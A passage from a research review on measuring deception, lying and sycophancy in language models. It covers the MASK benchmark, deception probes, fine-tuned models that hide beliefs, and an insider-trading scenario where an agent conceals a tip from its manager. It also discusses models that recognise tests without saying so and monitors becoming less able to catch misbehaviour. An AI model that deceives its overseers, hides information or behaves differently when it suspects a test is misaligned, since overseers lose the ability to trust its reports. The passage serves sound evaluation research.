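Measuring the first kind of lie requires establishing what the model believed when it spoke. Measuring strategic deception also requires establishing that the model made the statement partly because of the effect it expected on the listener. Shkolnikov illustrates the difference with a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and that it won't admit doing so. Someone who judged by outputs would then call it deceptive, although nothing in the system connects the two decisions.

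### Asking for the belief separately

MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, measures belief by asking for it in a separate conversation. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The procedure has three steps:

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, for instance by asking for text that serves somebody's interests.
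2. The researchers ask a neutral question about the same proposition three times. For yes/no propositions, they add two indirect questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief.
3. A judge model extracts the position that each reply takes on the proposition, and a program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief.

The verdict is "honest" if the model's statement matches its belief and "lie" if the two conflict. A third category covers evasive replies and cases where the model has no consistent belief. On 150 examples, the final verdicts matched hand labels 86.4% of the time. Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, outside the role it had been playing, whether its earlier statement had been true. Its answers matched the verdicts in 83.6% of the cases that were clearly honest or dishonest.

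This design separates lying from ignorance but doesn't check intent. Ren and colleagues tried to build intent into the prompts by choosing situations where the text would plausibly mislead someone. The benchmark also omits the belief questions for one of its six kinds of prompt. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes this kind as using a system prompt that gives the model private facts and encourages it to misrepresent them. The benchmark assumes that the model believes these facts, so a model that overlooked them would count as lying.

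### Turning three categories into one number

The MASK honesty score is 1 − *P*(lie), so evasive replies and missing beliefs count the same as honest answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the highest scorer among ten leading models from early 2025, lied on 26.6% of examples, for a score of 73.4%. No model was explicitly honest on more than 46% of examples, so at least 27 points of that score came from evasive replies and missing beliefs.

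An attribution study would have the same problem. In the invented example below, a model responds to 100 prompts, and three different patches each raise its honesty score by the same amount.

| | Honest | Evasive or no belief | Lie | 1 − *P*(lie) | Lies among clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 40 | 20 | 40 | 0.60 | 50% |
| Patch A: half of the lies become honest | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.80 | 25% |
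| Patch B: half of the lies become evasive | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.80 | 33% |
| Patch C: the model loses half of its beliefs | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0.80 | 50% |

Patch C damages the model's knowledge but does not change its willingness to lie. The share of lies among clear answers shows this, but it does not show when a model becomes more evasive, and it is unstable when there are few clear answers. Scoring the categories as 1, 0 and −1 would use all three but assume they are equally spaced, so it is safer to report the three shares separately.

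The same issue may affect one of Ren and colleagues' main findings. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to have lower honesty scores (a rank correlation of −0.60). Larger models also answered the belief questions consistently more often, so more of their false statements could count as lies. Part of the decline may therefore come from larger models knowing more. Ren and colleagues also calculate lying rates that exclude examples where a model has no consistent belief, which is the better comparison.

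Researchers who patch a model must also decide whether to measure its belief before or after the patch. If they measure it only before, a patch that gives the model a false belief will appear to cause lying. If they measure it only after, a patch that erases the relevant knowledge will appear to stop the lying. Measuring it both times, and excluding patches that change the model's answer to a neutral question, would remove most of these errors.

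### Probes for deception

A probe reads activations as the model generates its reply, so it doesn't need a second conversation. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish prompts that ask for honesty from prompts that ask for deception. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt this method. The prompts are paired with factual statements cut off five words before the end, and the probe is trained on the last five remaining tokens. A new reply's score is the probe's average over its tokens.

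Because the statements often break off before they become true or false, the probe mostly learns how an instruction to deceive changes the activations. It may not detect lies that arise without such an instruction.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. One of their test settings was a version of the insider-trading scenario. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold and measured a detection rate of 73.2% after correcting it.

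Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) covers more kinds of lie. Some of its models lie because of a prompt and others because of fine-tuning, such as one that conceals what it assumes about the user's gender. According to Cooney and colleagues, Liars' Bench found near-chance accuracy in many settings, both for probes and for a detector that asks the model unrelated yes/no questions after a suspected lie.

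Such failures are hard to interpret because a detector can also score badly if the models it is tested on aren't lying. A model fine-tuned to call the sky green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the phrase as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning states the hidden belief while the visible answer denies it. One reasons that the user is female, uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, and denies knowing the user's gender when asked. On questions unlike those in training, such as translations, the models based on Qwen 3.6 27B that hide a belief about the user's gender acted on that belief 78% of the time.

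The table compares detectors on these models and on the same base models when a prompt induced the lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rates for lies and for honest replies, so 0.5 is chance. All figures are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' type of probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
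| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A judge model that read the reasoning reached 0.82 on the trained models, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected cases where the reasoning revealed the belief.

The AUROC columns matter more for attribution than balanced accuracy, because an attribution study compares scores between two runs and needs no threshold. Balanced accuracy depends on a threshold, which the researchers set on ordinary instructions and replies. That threshold must be part of the reason the first probe's balanced accuracy fell to 0.52, since its AUROC is well above chance. Still, an AUROC of 0.75 means that one comparison in four puts the two scores in the wrong order.

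The first probe also did badly when Cooney and colleagues prompted a model, without fine-tuning it, to conceal the user's gender. Its poor performance therefore seems to depend on the kind of lie and not only on fine-tuning. The "did you lie?" probe did well on the prompted version (0.85), so fine-tuning probably explains its decline. However, that probe measures the model's state after someone asks about lying, which may differ from its state when it made the statement.

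A model's answer to a later question can report a belief it already held, but it can also create one when the question is asked. Shkolnikov told two models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, and so the same internal state, yet when Shkolnikov then asked which option they had chosen, the answers were spread over all ten. When the conversation contained an actual secret choice, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability.

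### The dispute over labels

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers cannot tell whether any deception detector works, because they lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception.

Deceptive behaviour can be a conditioned response. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may give its owner the false belief that it needs the toilet, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. To find out, one could check whether the dog stops whining when its owner is plainly sceptical. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may be trying to mislead them, or it may only have learned to respond that way to the name.

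The model may be playing a role. In one MASK prompt, the model is a secret service agent who must hide a security incident from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, which suggests that it was writing a story, but MASK would count the reply as a lie.

A prompt can also change what the model believes. In a test inspired by Liars' Bench, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to talk Gemini out of that claim. With MASK prompts, by contrast, asking Gemini to stop role-playing nearly always made it identify itself as Gemini again. A researcher who took Gemini's usual answer as its belief would label its claim to be Qwen a lie, though the claim may have been sincere.

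One defense of this research, from Kretschmar and colleagues, is to study lying instead of deception, which removes the need to establish intent. Smith and colleagues answer that belief remains just as hard to establish. Another defense, from Cooney and colleagues, is to verify the belief, but they concede that this is circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says already amounts to detecting the lie. Their method works only for lies that show up in the model's written reasoning.

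Cooney and colleagues also distinguish two uses for lie detectors. They consider high-confidence claims about what a model believes out of reach, but argue that a detector can help auditors even if it picks up something that merely accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour. This is a good argument for using lie detectors as alarms, but it does not support using them for attribution, because a metric that tracks general misbehaviour would identify the causes of that misbehaviour rather than the causes of lying.

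Testing closely related situations, as Smith and colleagues recommend, is a more promising approach for attribution. A researcher who cannot label an individual reply as deceptive may be able to show that the model's preference for a falsehood depends on whether the falsehood could fool anyone.

### Three metrics for one denial

Shkolnikov ran such a test with an insider-trading scenario adapted from work by Scheurer and colleagues. A trading agent called Alpha acts on a confidential tip about a merger and later has to report to a manager, Amy. The question is "Did non-public information reach you before the announcement?", so "No" is false. Amy knows only what Alpha reports in one version, but already knows about the tip in the other.

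Three metrics could describe Alpha's answer:

- **Log-odds** of the false answer against the true one, *L* = log *P*("No") − log *P*("Yes").
- **Probe score**, averaged over the tokens of the reply.
- **Judged honesty**, which is 0 if the reply contradicts the model's belief and 1 otherwise, as in MASK.

The table gives the reading each measure would produce. For the probe, it gives what a good deception probe should show, because the actual reading depends on how the probe was trained.

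| Situation | *L* | Probe score | Judged honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha says "No" to an Amy who doesn't know | positive | high | 0 |
| Alpha says "No" to an Amy who does | positive | low | 0 |
| Alpha says "No" after overlooking the tip | positive | low | 0 if the judge assumes the belief |
| The model prefers "Yes", but random sampling picks "No" | negative | low | 0 |
| Alpha mentions only public research | says nothing about this reply | high | 1 |

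One advantage of log-odds is that they measure the model's preference before sampling. In a separate test with equipment logs, Shkolnikov found that when the sampling rule allowed the false answer, about one in five sampled answers was false, even though the models mostly preferred the true one. Log-odds and the probe score are also differentiable, unlike judged honesty. Of the three, only judged honesty checks a belief, and only if someone asks for that belief. The probe could in principle handle every row, but an instruction-trained probe might respond as strongly to the second row as to the first.

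Comparing the two versions of the scenario improves on any single reading. Let

$$E = L_{\text{unaware}} - L_{\text{aware}} .$$

In an invented example, model A has log-odds of 3 whether or not Amy knows, so *E* is 0. Model B has log-odds of 1 when she doesn't know and −2 when she does, so *E* is 3. Model A is more likely to say something false, but only model B's preference depends on what Amy could be made to believe.

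Shkolnikov measured this difference in probability rather than log-odds. On average, Gemma 4 26B preferred concealment by 33 percentage points more when Amy didn't know, and Qwen 3.6 27B by 13 points more. The effect depended strongly on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively worded questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively worded ones. A general lean toward "No" may explain part of this. If the lean shifted both log-odds equally, it would cancel out of *E* but not out of a difference in probabilities. Recomputing the effects in log-odds would therefore show how much of the dependence remains.

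The two versions also differ in more than Amy's knowledge. The sentence that informs Amy repeats that someone told Alpha about the merger before it was public, and this repetition could by itself make "Yes" more likely. Shkolnikov's follow-up on the wording was inconclusive. A useful control would give the same information to a colleague who will never read the report, instead of to Amy. If the model still conceals the tip from Amy, then the difference comes from her knowledge rather than the repetition.

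With that control, the scenario would make a good contrast pair for patching. The clean run would have the uninformed manager, the corrupted run would have the informed one, and *L* would be the metric. The resulting map would leave out components that only favour "No" or recall the tip, since both runs use them equally.

### Instructed lies and chosen lies

Most studies get lies by telling the model to lie, because this is easy and the labels are clear. *Representations in Motion* (2026) patches average activations from a lying prompt into the run on an honest prompt to find the attention heads that drive the lie. It also measures how far the patch rotates the internal direction for factuality, as a share of the rotation between the two original runs. A value of 1 means the patch rotates the direction as much as the lying prompt does. This ratio compares only the sizes of the rotations,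 so a patch that rotated the direction toward something else could also score 1.

The two prompts in any such contrast differ in their instructions, so heads that carry information about the instruction will score highly, as they might for an instruction to answer in French. A model that lies without being told to may not use these heads. The "factual lying" task in which Pandey found heads shared with sycophancy is also limited because it contains false statements but no lie.

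Shkolnikov provides some evidence that the difference matters. One prompt gave Alpha a motive for concealment: the compliance department would reverse the trade if the report named the source. A second prompt added the tactic of describing the trade as the result of public analysis. This raised the preference for concealment by another 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Both models were thus much readier to carry out a deceptive plan they were given than to adopt one themselves. The comparison measures only the amount of deception, so it doesn't show whether the two kinds use the same heads.

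*The Point of No Return* studied lies that nobody requested. Its five settings reward deception without mentioning it. In one, a car seller knows about hidden defects, and in another, a job candidate can invent a better offer. The program that runs each setting stores the facts and labels each outcome automatically. To find where a model commits to deception, the researchers kept its reasoning up to a given sentence, sampled 50 continuations, and recorded the share that ended in deception. If one sentence raised this share by more than 30 percentage points, they counted it as the point of commitment.

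They then compared a deceptive sentence with an honest one sampled from the same point, so both runs share the prompt and all earlier reasoning. The metric was the log probability of the deceptive sentence. Patching activations from the honest run into the top-ranked heads (0.8% to 8.3% of all heads) lowered the average probability per token by 45.5% to 75.4% in the card game used to select those heads. In the other four settings, patching the same heads lowered it by 30.7% to 77.3%. Patching randomly chosen heads usually lowered it by less than 15%.

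These percentages understate the effect on the wording and are weak evidence of the effect on behaviour. Halving the probability of every token makes a 20-token sentence about a million times less likely, but the model could still deceive using different words. The researchers tested behaviour separately by steering one model at the selected heads for 50 tokens. Deceptive outcomes fell modestly, from 63.0% to 51.9%, though the intervention was deliberately brief.

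The map also covers only runs with an abrupt point of commitment, which made up between 16.0% and 58.2% of deceptive runs, depending on the model. Different heads may be behind gradual drift into deception. The researchers also acknowledge that the labels are based on actions, not intent. In a maze game where a guide earns money for every instruction, any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the model cannot find that path. Asking the same model for the shortest path when it has nothing to gain would identify those errors, much as the neutral questions do in MASK.

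### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognizes a test may be honest only because it is being tested, or may treat the scenario as a game in which a lie harms nobody. Either way, the metric would measure how the model responds to being tested. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who was most likely to have written various system prompts, it often named an AI safety or machine-learning researcher for MASK prompts but rarely for prompts from real applications. The question itself may have made Gemini suspect a test, though the stage directions in its replies appeared without any such question.

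Models do not always mention it when they suspect they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, from a policy think tank, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test would therefore probably leave most of the affected runs in the data. The AI Security Institute gives models' growing awareness of evaluations as one reason to interpret its own sabotage tests cautiously.

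The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening. Monitors typically read an agent's actions and written reasoning. Cooney and colleagues also use written reasoning to verify what a model believes, so if it becomes less informative, researchers will lose one of their best sources of labels as well as a safeguard.

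Test awareness distorts an attribution map most when it differs between the two runs. A prompt about a secret agent under the White House looks far more artificial than a neutral question about the same fact, so patching between them would also pick up components that respond to artificiality. Matching the prompts for how realistic they seem to the model, or using two versions of one scenario, would reduce the problem. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, argues that outside testers need access to a model's internals to deal with test awareness that the model doesn't express, and points to alignment tests of Claude Mythos Preview that used steering. Attribution researchers, who already have this access, could compute the map once normally and once while suppressing a direction for test awareness, then check whether the same heads still drive the false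 answer.

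## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the eight cases. A difference between log probabilities measures a model's preference between words or texts on at least an interval scale. In the first row, that preference is all the number is meant to measure. In the other rows, nobody has shown that the number measures the trait on more than an ordinal scale.

| Construct | Contrast pair | Number read off | Scale type | Evidence of validity | Known distortion |
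|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name or fact | one name or subject swapped | logit difference | interval | the choice is the behaviour | rises when the wrong answer falls |
| Refusal | harmful and harmless request | log-odds of refusal openings | interval for openings, ordinal for refusal | most refusals share an opening | mixes recognizing harm with declining |
| Switching to the user's answer | with and without a wrong opinion | logit difference of two letters | interval for letters, ordinal for sycophancy | similar early heads in four formats | covers only questions where the model switched |
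| Sycophancy compared with lying | wrong and correct opinion | change in a head's output | ratio for the change, unknown for sycophancy | silencing shared heads changes deference | may reflect truth, or "yes" and "no" |
| Traits of long replies | one word changed in the prompt | log probability of one stored reply minus another | interval for the two texts, ordinal for the trait | top-ranked heads steer better than random ones | length, topic and tone |
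| Trait as a direction | trait present, and removed or reversed | coordinate | interval for the activation, unknown for the trait | restoring the coordinate restores refusal | includes anything else that differed |
| Sycophancy in whole replies | with and without an intervention | judge's rating | ordinal | agrees with people, unevenly | warmth, length and damaged text |
| Deception | listener who can or cannot be fooled | log-odds of the false answer | interval for the answer, ordinal for deception | depends on the listener's knowledge | wording, role-play and suspicion of a test |

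Most of the evidence in the fifth column shows that a number is connected to a behaviour, but much less of it distinguishes that behaviour from related ones. Research on answer switching has done the most to make this distinction, and its results fill part of a multitrait-multimethod table.

### A partial table for answer switching

Each measure in this table is an attribution map, a list with one effect per early attention head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The correlations come from Chen and colleagues, who do not give the reliabilities that would go in the brackets. A dash marks any missing value.

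| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opinion names a letter | (–) | | | | | |
| 2. Opinion on a free-form question | .85 | (–) | | | | |
| 3. Opinion describes the answer | .86 | – | (–) | | | |
| 4. Opinion in a dialogue | .73 | – | – | (–) | | |
| 5. Doubt only, in a dialogue | – | – | – | .27 | (–) | |
| 6. No opinion, labels swapped | .26 | – | – | – | – | (–) |

Mechanistic Validity, a 2026 online framework for judging claims about circuits, recommends applying Campbell and Fiske's requirements to attribution maps. The early heads' maps for a stated opinion correlate at 0.73 to 0.86 across formats, but only at 0.26 with the map for ordinary answering. The data can't show whether maps that share neither trait nor method agree even less, because the cells for those pairs are empty.

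For late heads, only the correlation between measures 1 and 6 is available, and at 0.85 it does not separate deference from ordinary answering.

The 0.26 for early heads is weak evidence by itself, but another experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the separation. They took a head's output from one trivia question and inserted it into an unrelated one. Outputs from late heads transferred the first question's wrong answer. Outputs from opinion heads did so only about a fifth as strongly, which suggests that these heads point to an answer in their own prompt and do not carry its content.

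Doubt without a named answer behaves like a separate trait. Its map correlates at only 0.27 with the map for a named answer, although both seem to come from dialogues. Noise could also produce a low correlation. In classical test theory, the correlation between two measures with independent errors cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the dialogue map had a reliability of 0.8 and the doubt map 0.2, their correlation could not exceed 0.4 even if they measured the same thing. A shortage of data is an unlikely cause, since doubt changed the model's answer on 38.6% of the screened questions, compared with 32.8% for the original opinion prompt.

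The same rule gives a rough lower bound on the reliability of the opinion maps. Measures 1 and 2 use different questions, so their errors are probably independent. If so, their correlation of 0.85 means that each has a reliability of at least 0.72 (0.85 squared).

Completing the table would take ten more correlations and six reliabilities. Researchers could estimate the reliabilities by splitting the questions at random, making a map from each half and correlating the two maps. The table also needs a method that uses neither patching nor a logit difference, such as disabling each head and rating the model's free replies. Adding praise and refusal as traits would make the discriminant evidence much stronger.

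### How reliable attribution maps are

Circuit studies give reason to check any map's reliability before interpreting it. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of published settings, such as the metric, the way of disabling edges and the kind of corrupted prompt. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a claim about its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different claims 73.2% of the time. The median overlap between two circuits was 4% of their combined edges.

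The choice of metric affected the claims more than any other setting, but 59.4% of pairs still disagreed when the metric was fixed. Much of the remaining disagreement reflected circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the claim, the figure fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The study covers one task in one small model, and 52% of the combinations that produced a circuit used the same metric, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. The rates also measure disagreement between analysts who make different choices, which is a broader problem than unreliability.

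Reliability in the narrow sense is whether an analysis gives the same result when repeated with new prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) resampled the data and obtained circuits that differed in structure and matched the model's behaviour less well. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reduced this variation by adding up gradients more exactly, but a better estimate cannot remove differences between sentence templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

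Lists of edges probably make the underlying scores look less stable than they are, because a small change in a score can move an edge across the cut-off. Chen and colleagues' maps for letters and trivia questions correlated at 0.85, but their top-ten lists shared eight of the twelve heads that appeared in either list (67%). Reporting correlations between complete maps avoids this problem.

### Recurring and specific distortions

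Three distortions appear in nearly every case. The contrasted examples differ in something besides the trait, such as topic, tone or the mention of a letter. Damage to the model can look like a change in behaviour, whether the metric is a logit difference, a safety classifier's label or an honesty score. Researchers often keep only examples where the behaviour is clear, which removes the cases that could distinguish it from similar behaviours. For example, Arditi and colleagues discarded harmful prompts that scored as non-refusals, and Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which the model switched answers.

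Other distortions come from the type of number used, so they would arise with any trait measured the same way. Reply length affects both ratings and numbers computed from stored replies. Arbitrary spacing between points on the scale affects ratings most.

A few measurement problems are specific to one behaviour. Refusal is hard to separate from recognizing harm, and sycophancy is hard to separate from agreement and reasonable trust in the user. Deception depends on what the model believes and whether it takes the situation to be real.

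A crude metric is less of a problem for refusal than for sycophancy or deception, because people can usually recognize a refusal from the request and the reply. Habibi and colleagues could therefore check the phrase "I can't" against thousands of labelled replies. Recognizing sycophancy also requires knowing what the model would have answered without the user's opinion. Recognizing deception requires evidence about the model's beliefs and aims, so researchers have no equally simple label to correct a metric against.

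Refusals also tend to start in a few standard ways, and interventions can greatly change how often they occur. In Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu's study, steering cut refusals from 98.4% to 3.1%, a difference so large that a few misclassified replies would hardly affect it. Such errors matter more when the effect is small, and a better metric would not fix a contrast that mixes harm with refusal.

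### Which causal claims an intervention supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims by the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has three rungs.

| Rung | Evidence about refusal | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | activations predict refusal | refusal can be read from this layer |
| Intervention | replacing activations changes the refusal rate | intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions |
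| Counterfactual | for one prompt that got past the model's safeguards, a specific change would have led to refusal | this change would have prevented that failure |

Activation patching provides evidence on the second rung. It does not show that the patched components are the only refusal mechanism, since others might have the same effect. It also does not show that the result extends to new attacks.

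Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that 53.5% used language that could imply more than the method supported. The share fell to 47% when they excused conventional phrases such as "the circuit". Language models did most of the coding, and their ratings of claim strength agreed only moderately, so the figures are approximate.

The third rung, counterfactuals, is easier to reach in a neural network than in medicine, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, but nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Joshi and colleagues leave open when such patching answers a counterfactual question as they define it. For attribution studies, uniqueness and generalization seem to be the larger obstacles.

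### One proxy that predicts behaviour

On a pragmatic view, one metric is enough if it predicts what the model does when researchers intervene. Joshi and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal of this kind by Neel Nanda and others, who would judge interpretability by success on well-chosen proxy tasks. A developer who wants fewer refusals of harmless questions needs a number that falls when those refusals become rarer, but doesn't have to define refusal. A proxy that is quick to compute also lets researchers test more components.

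Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy supports wider conclusions only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. In the haiku experiment, for example, steering produced more critical reviews, but this did not show that the model had become less deferential. The pragmatic view is convincing when researchers test the behaviour they care about, but much weaker when they test one behaviour and report the result as a trait.

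### Several metrics for one behaviour

Mahale's results are the best argument for reporting several metrics, because a second metric may reverse the conclusion drawn from the first. Reporting more metrics also takes little extra work, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out.

More metrics also give researchers more chances to pick a favourable result. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes that they register a prediction before generating the test data, then intervene with controls and test the claim outside the original distribution. Registration limits selective reporting, but it doesn't remove errors that the metrics share. For example, four refusal metrics computed on the same harmful and harmless prompts will all respond to harm, so their agreement is poor evidence that any of them isolates refusal.

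### Splitting the construct first

If "sycophancy" covers several behaviours with different causes, an attribution map averaged over them may describe none of them. Different attention heads are involved when a user names an answer than when the user only expresses doubt, and Vennemeyer and colleagues could steer agreement and praise separately. Joshi and colleagues add that a feature's label depends on the contrast used to identify it. A feature called "honesty" could just as accurately be called "formality" if the honest examples in the contrast are also more formal.

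Knowing when to stop splitting constructs is hard. Wu and colleagues found different circuits for different templates of the same grammatical task, and nobody would call each template a separate trait. One rule, based on a multitrait-multimethod table, is to split a construct when interventions can change its parts separately and each part gives similar results across methods. By that rule, the case for splitting named opinions from bare doubt is good but incomplete, because Chen and colleagues measured doubt in only one format. Of the four positions, splitting constructs addresses the most serious errors in the eight cases, because neither a better proxy nor more metrics can correct a contrast that mixes two traits.

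### A structured verdict

The remaining position rejects a single score for the quality of the evidence. Mechanistic Validity applies to claims of the form "component C implements computation T in model M" and judges them on five types of validity:

- **Construct:** is the claimed entity a coherent concept that could turn out to be wrong?
- **Measurement:** are the instruments reliable, and do they beat suitable baselines?
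- **Internal:** does the evidence show that the component does the computation?
- **External:** does the result hold for other prompts, intervention strengths and models?
- **Interpretive:** does the description go beyond the evidence?

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* lets the weakest type limit the overall verdict, because averaging would let a strong result on one type hide a failure on another. The verdicts run from "proposed" through "causally suggestive", "mechanistically supported" and "triangulated" to "validated", with separate ones for evidence that fits several explanations equally well and for evidence against the claim. Each verdict includes the strongest and weakest evidence, the main gap and the scope.

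The framework sets a reliability threshold of 0.7. In Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Validity*, an instrument passes if its scores on two independent samples of prompts correlate at 0.7 or more, or if the main metric's 95% confidence interval is at most 0.10 wide. Reliability is the share of variance that comes from real differences,

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2},$$

where $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the true scores and $\sigma_E^2$ that of the errors. The page describes anything below 0.7 as more noise than signal, but by this formula the two are equal at 0.5. The 0.7 is a convention from a 1978 psychometrics textbook. It may also be too low for comparing maps, because two maps with reliabilities of 0.7 cannot be expected to correlate above 0.7 even if they measure exactly the same trait. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), which proposes its own five-part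 evaluation, acknowledges that such thresholds may lack a theoretical basis.

The framework is also unfinished. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* ranks "triangulated" below "mechanistically supported", but *Verdicts* ranks it above. *The Five Validity Types* also states that no published paper has reached "validated", while *Verdicts* gives a study of modular addition in a toy model as an example of that verdict.

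A more basic limitation for sycophancy and deception is that the framework evaluates claims about circuits more than the behavioural metrics behind them. A circuit that raises the logit of "I" could be necessary, sufficient and reliable without having much to do with refusal. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M6 — Construct Coverage* comes closest to addressing this problem. Under it, researchers state what an instrument is supposed to measure and what it actually measures. Faithfulness, for instance, is supposed to compare a circuit's behaviour with the full model's, but may compare only one logit difference on one set of prompts. An attribution study would need the same analysis for the logit difference itself, including a comparison with the model's free replies.

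### Checking a hypothetical sycophancy study

Suppose researchers patch every attention head in a chat model on 600 multiple-choice questions. Ten early heads restore most of the logit difference between the correct letter and the user's wrong one, so the researchers call them "the sycophancy heads". All the results below are invented.

1. **State the claim narrowly.** The evidence so far supports this much: "on these questions, restoring these heads' outputs makes the user's wrong letter less likely relative to the correct one."
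2. **Test the contrast.** The researchers replace the opinion with "One of the listed options is B". Three heads respond just as strongly, so they may only register the letter. Seven remain.
3. **Measure reliability.** Maps from two random halves of the questions correlate at 0.62. Each half has only 300 questions, so the reliability of the full map is higher. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates it as 2 × 0.62 / (1 + 0.62) = 0.77.
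4. **Compare methods and traits.** The map correlates at 0.75 with one from free-form questions. The researchers also make a map from questions that the model gets wrong alone and right after a *correct* opinion. It correlates with the original at 0.72. The heads seem to carry any answer the user states, including answers the model should accept.
5. **Change the scale.** With probabilities in place of logits, six of the seven heads stay in the top ten. The seventh needs a caveat.
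6. **Test free replies on new questions.** Disabling the seven heads lowers switching to a wrong answer from 40% to 22%, while disabling seven random early heads leaves it at 39%. Switching after "Are you sure?" hardly changes. But the model also accepts correct suggestions less often, 45% of the time compared with 70% before.
7. **Give the uncertainty.** Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, recommends specifying which inputs and interventions an average covers before putting an interval around it. By the simplest bound in that paper, estimating a rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 questions. The bound is conservative, and it assumes that the researchers fixed the number in advance. Asiaee's version for patching effects also cuts them off at 0 and 1, which would hide heads that work against the user's answer, so those need a separate report.
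8. **Write the verdict.** "In this model, seven early heads help carry an answer stated by the user, whether it is right or wrong. Disabling them reduces switching to wrong answers and also makes the model harder to correct. They have little effect when the user only expresses doubt, and we did not test praise."

The original claim about sycophancy would stay at "causally suggestive" on Mechanistic Validity's scale, because the heads are not specific to sycophancy. A higher rating would require finding heads that affect the acceptance of wrong suggestions much more than the acceptance of correct ones.
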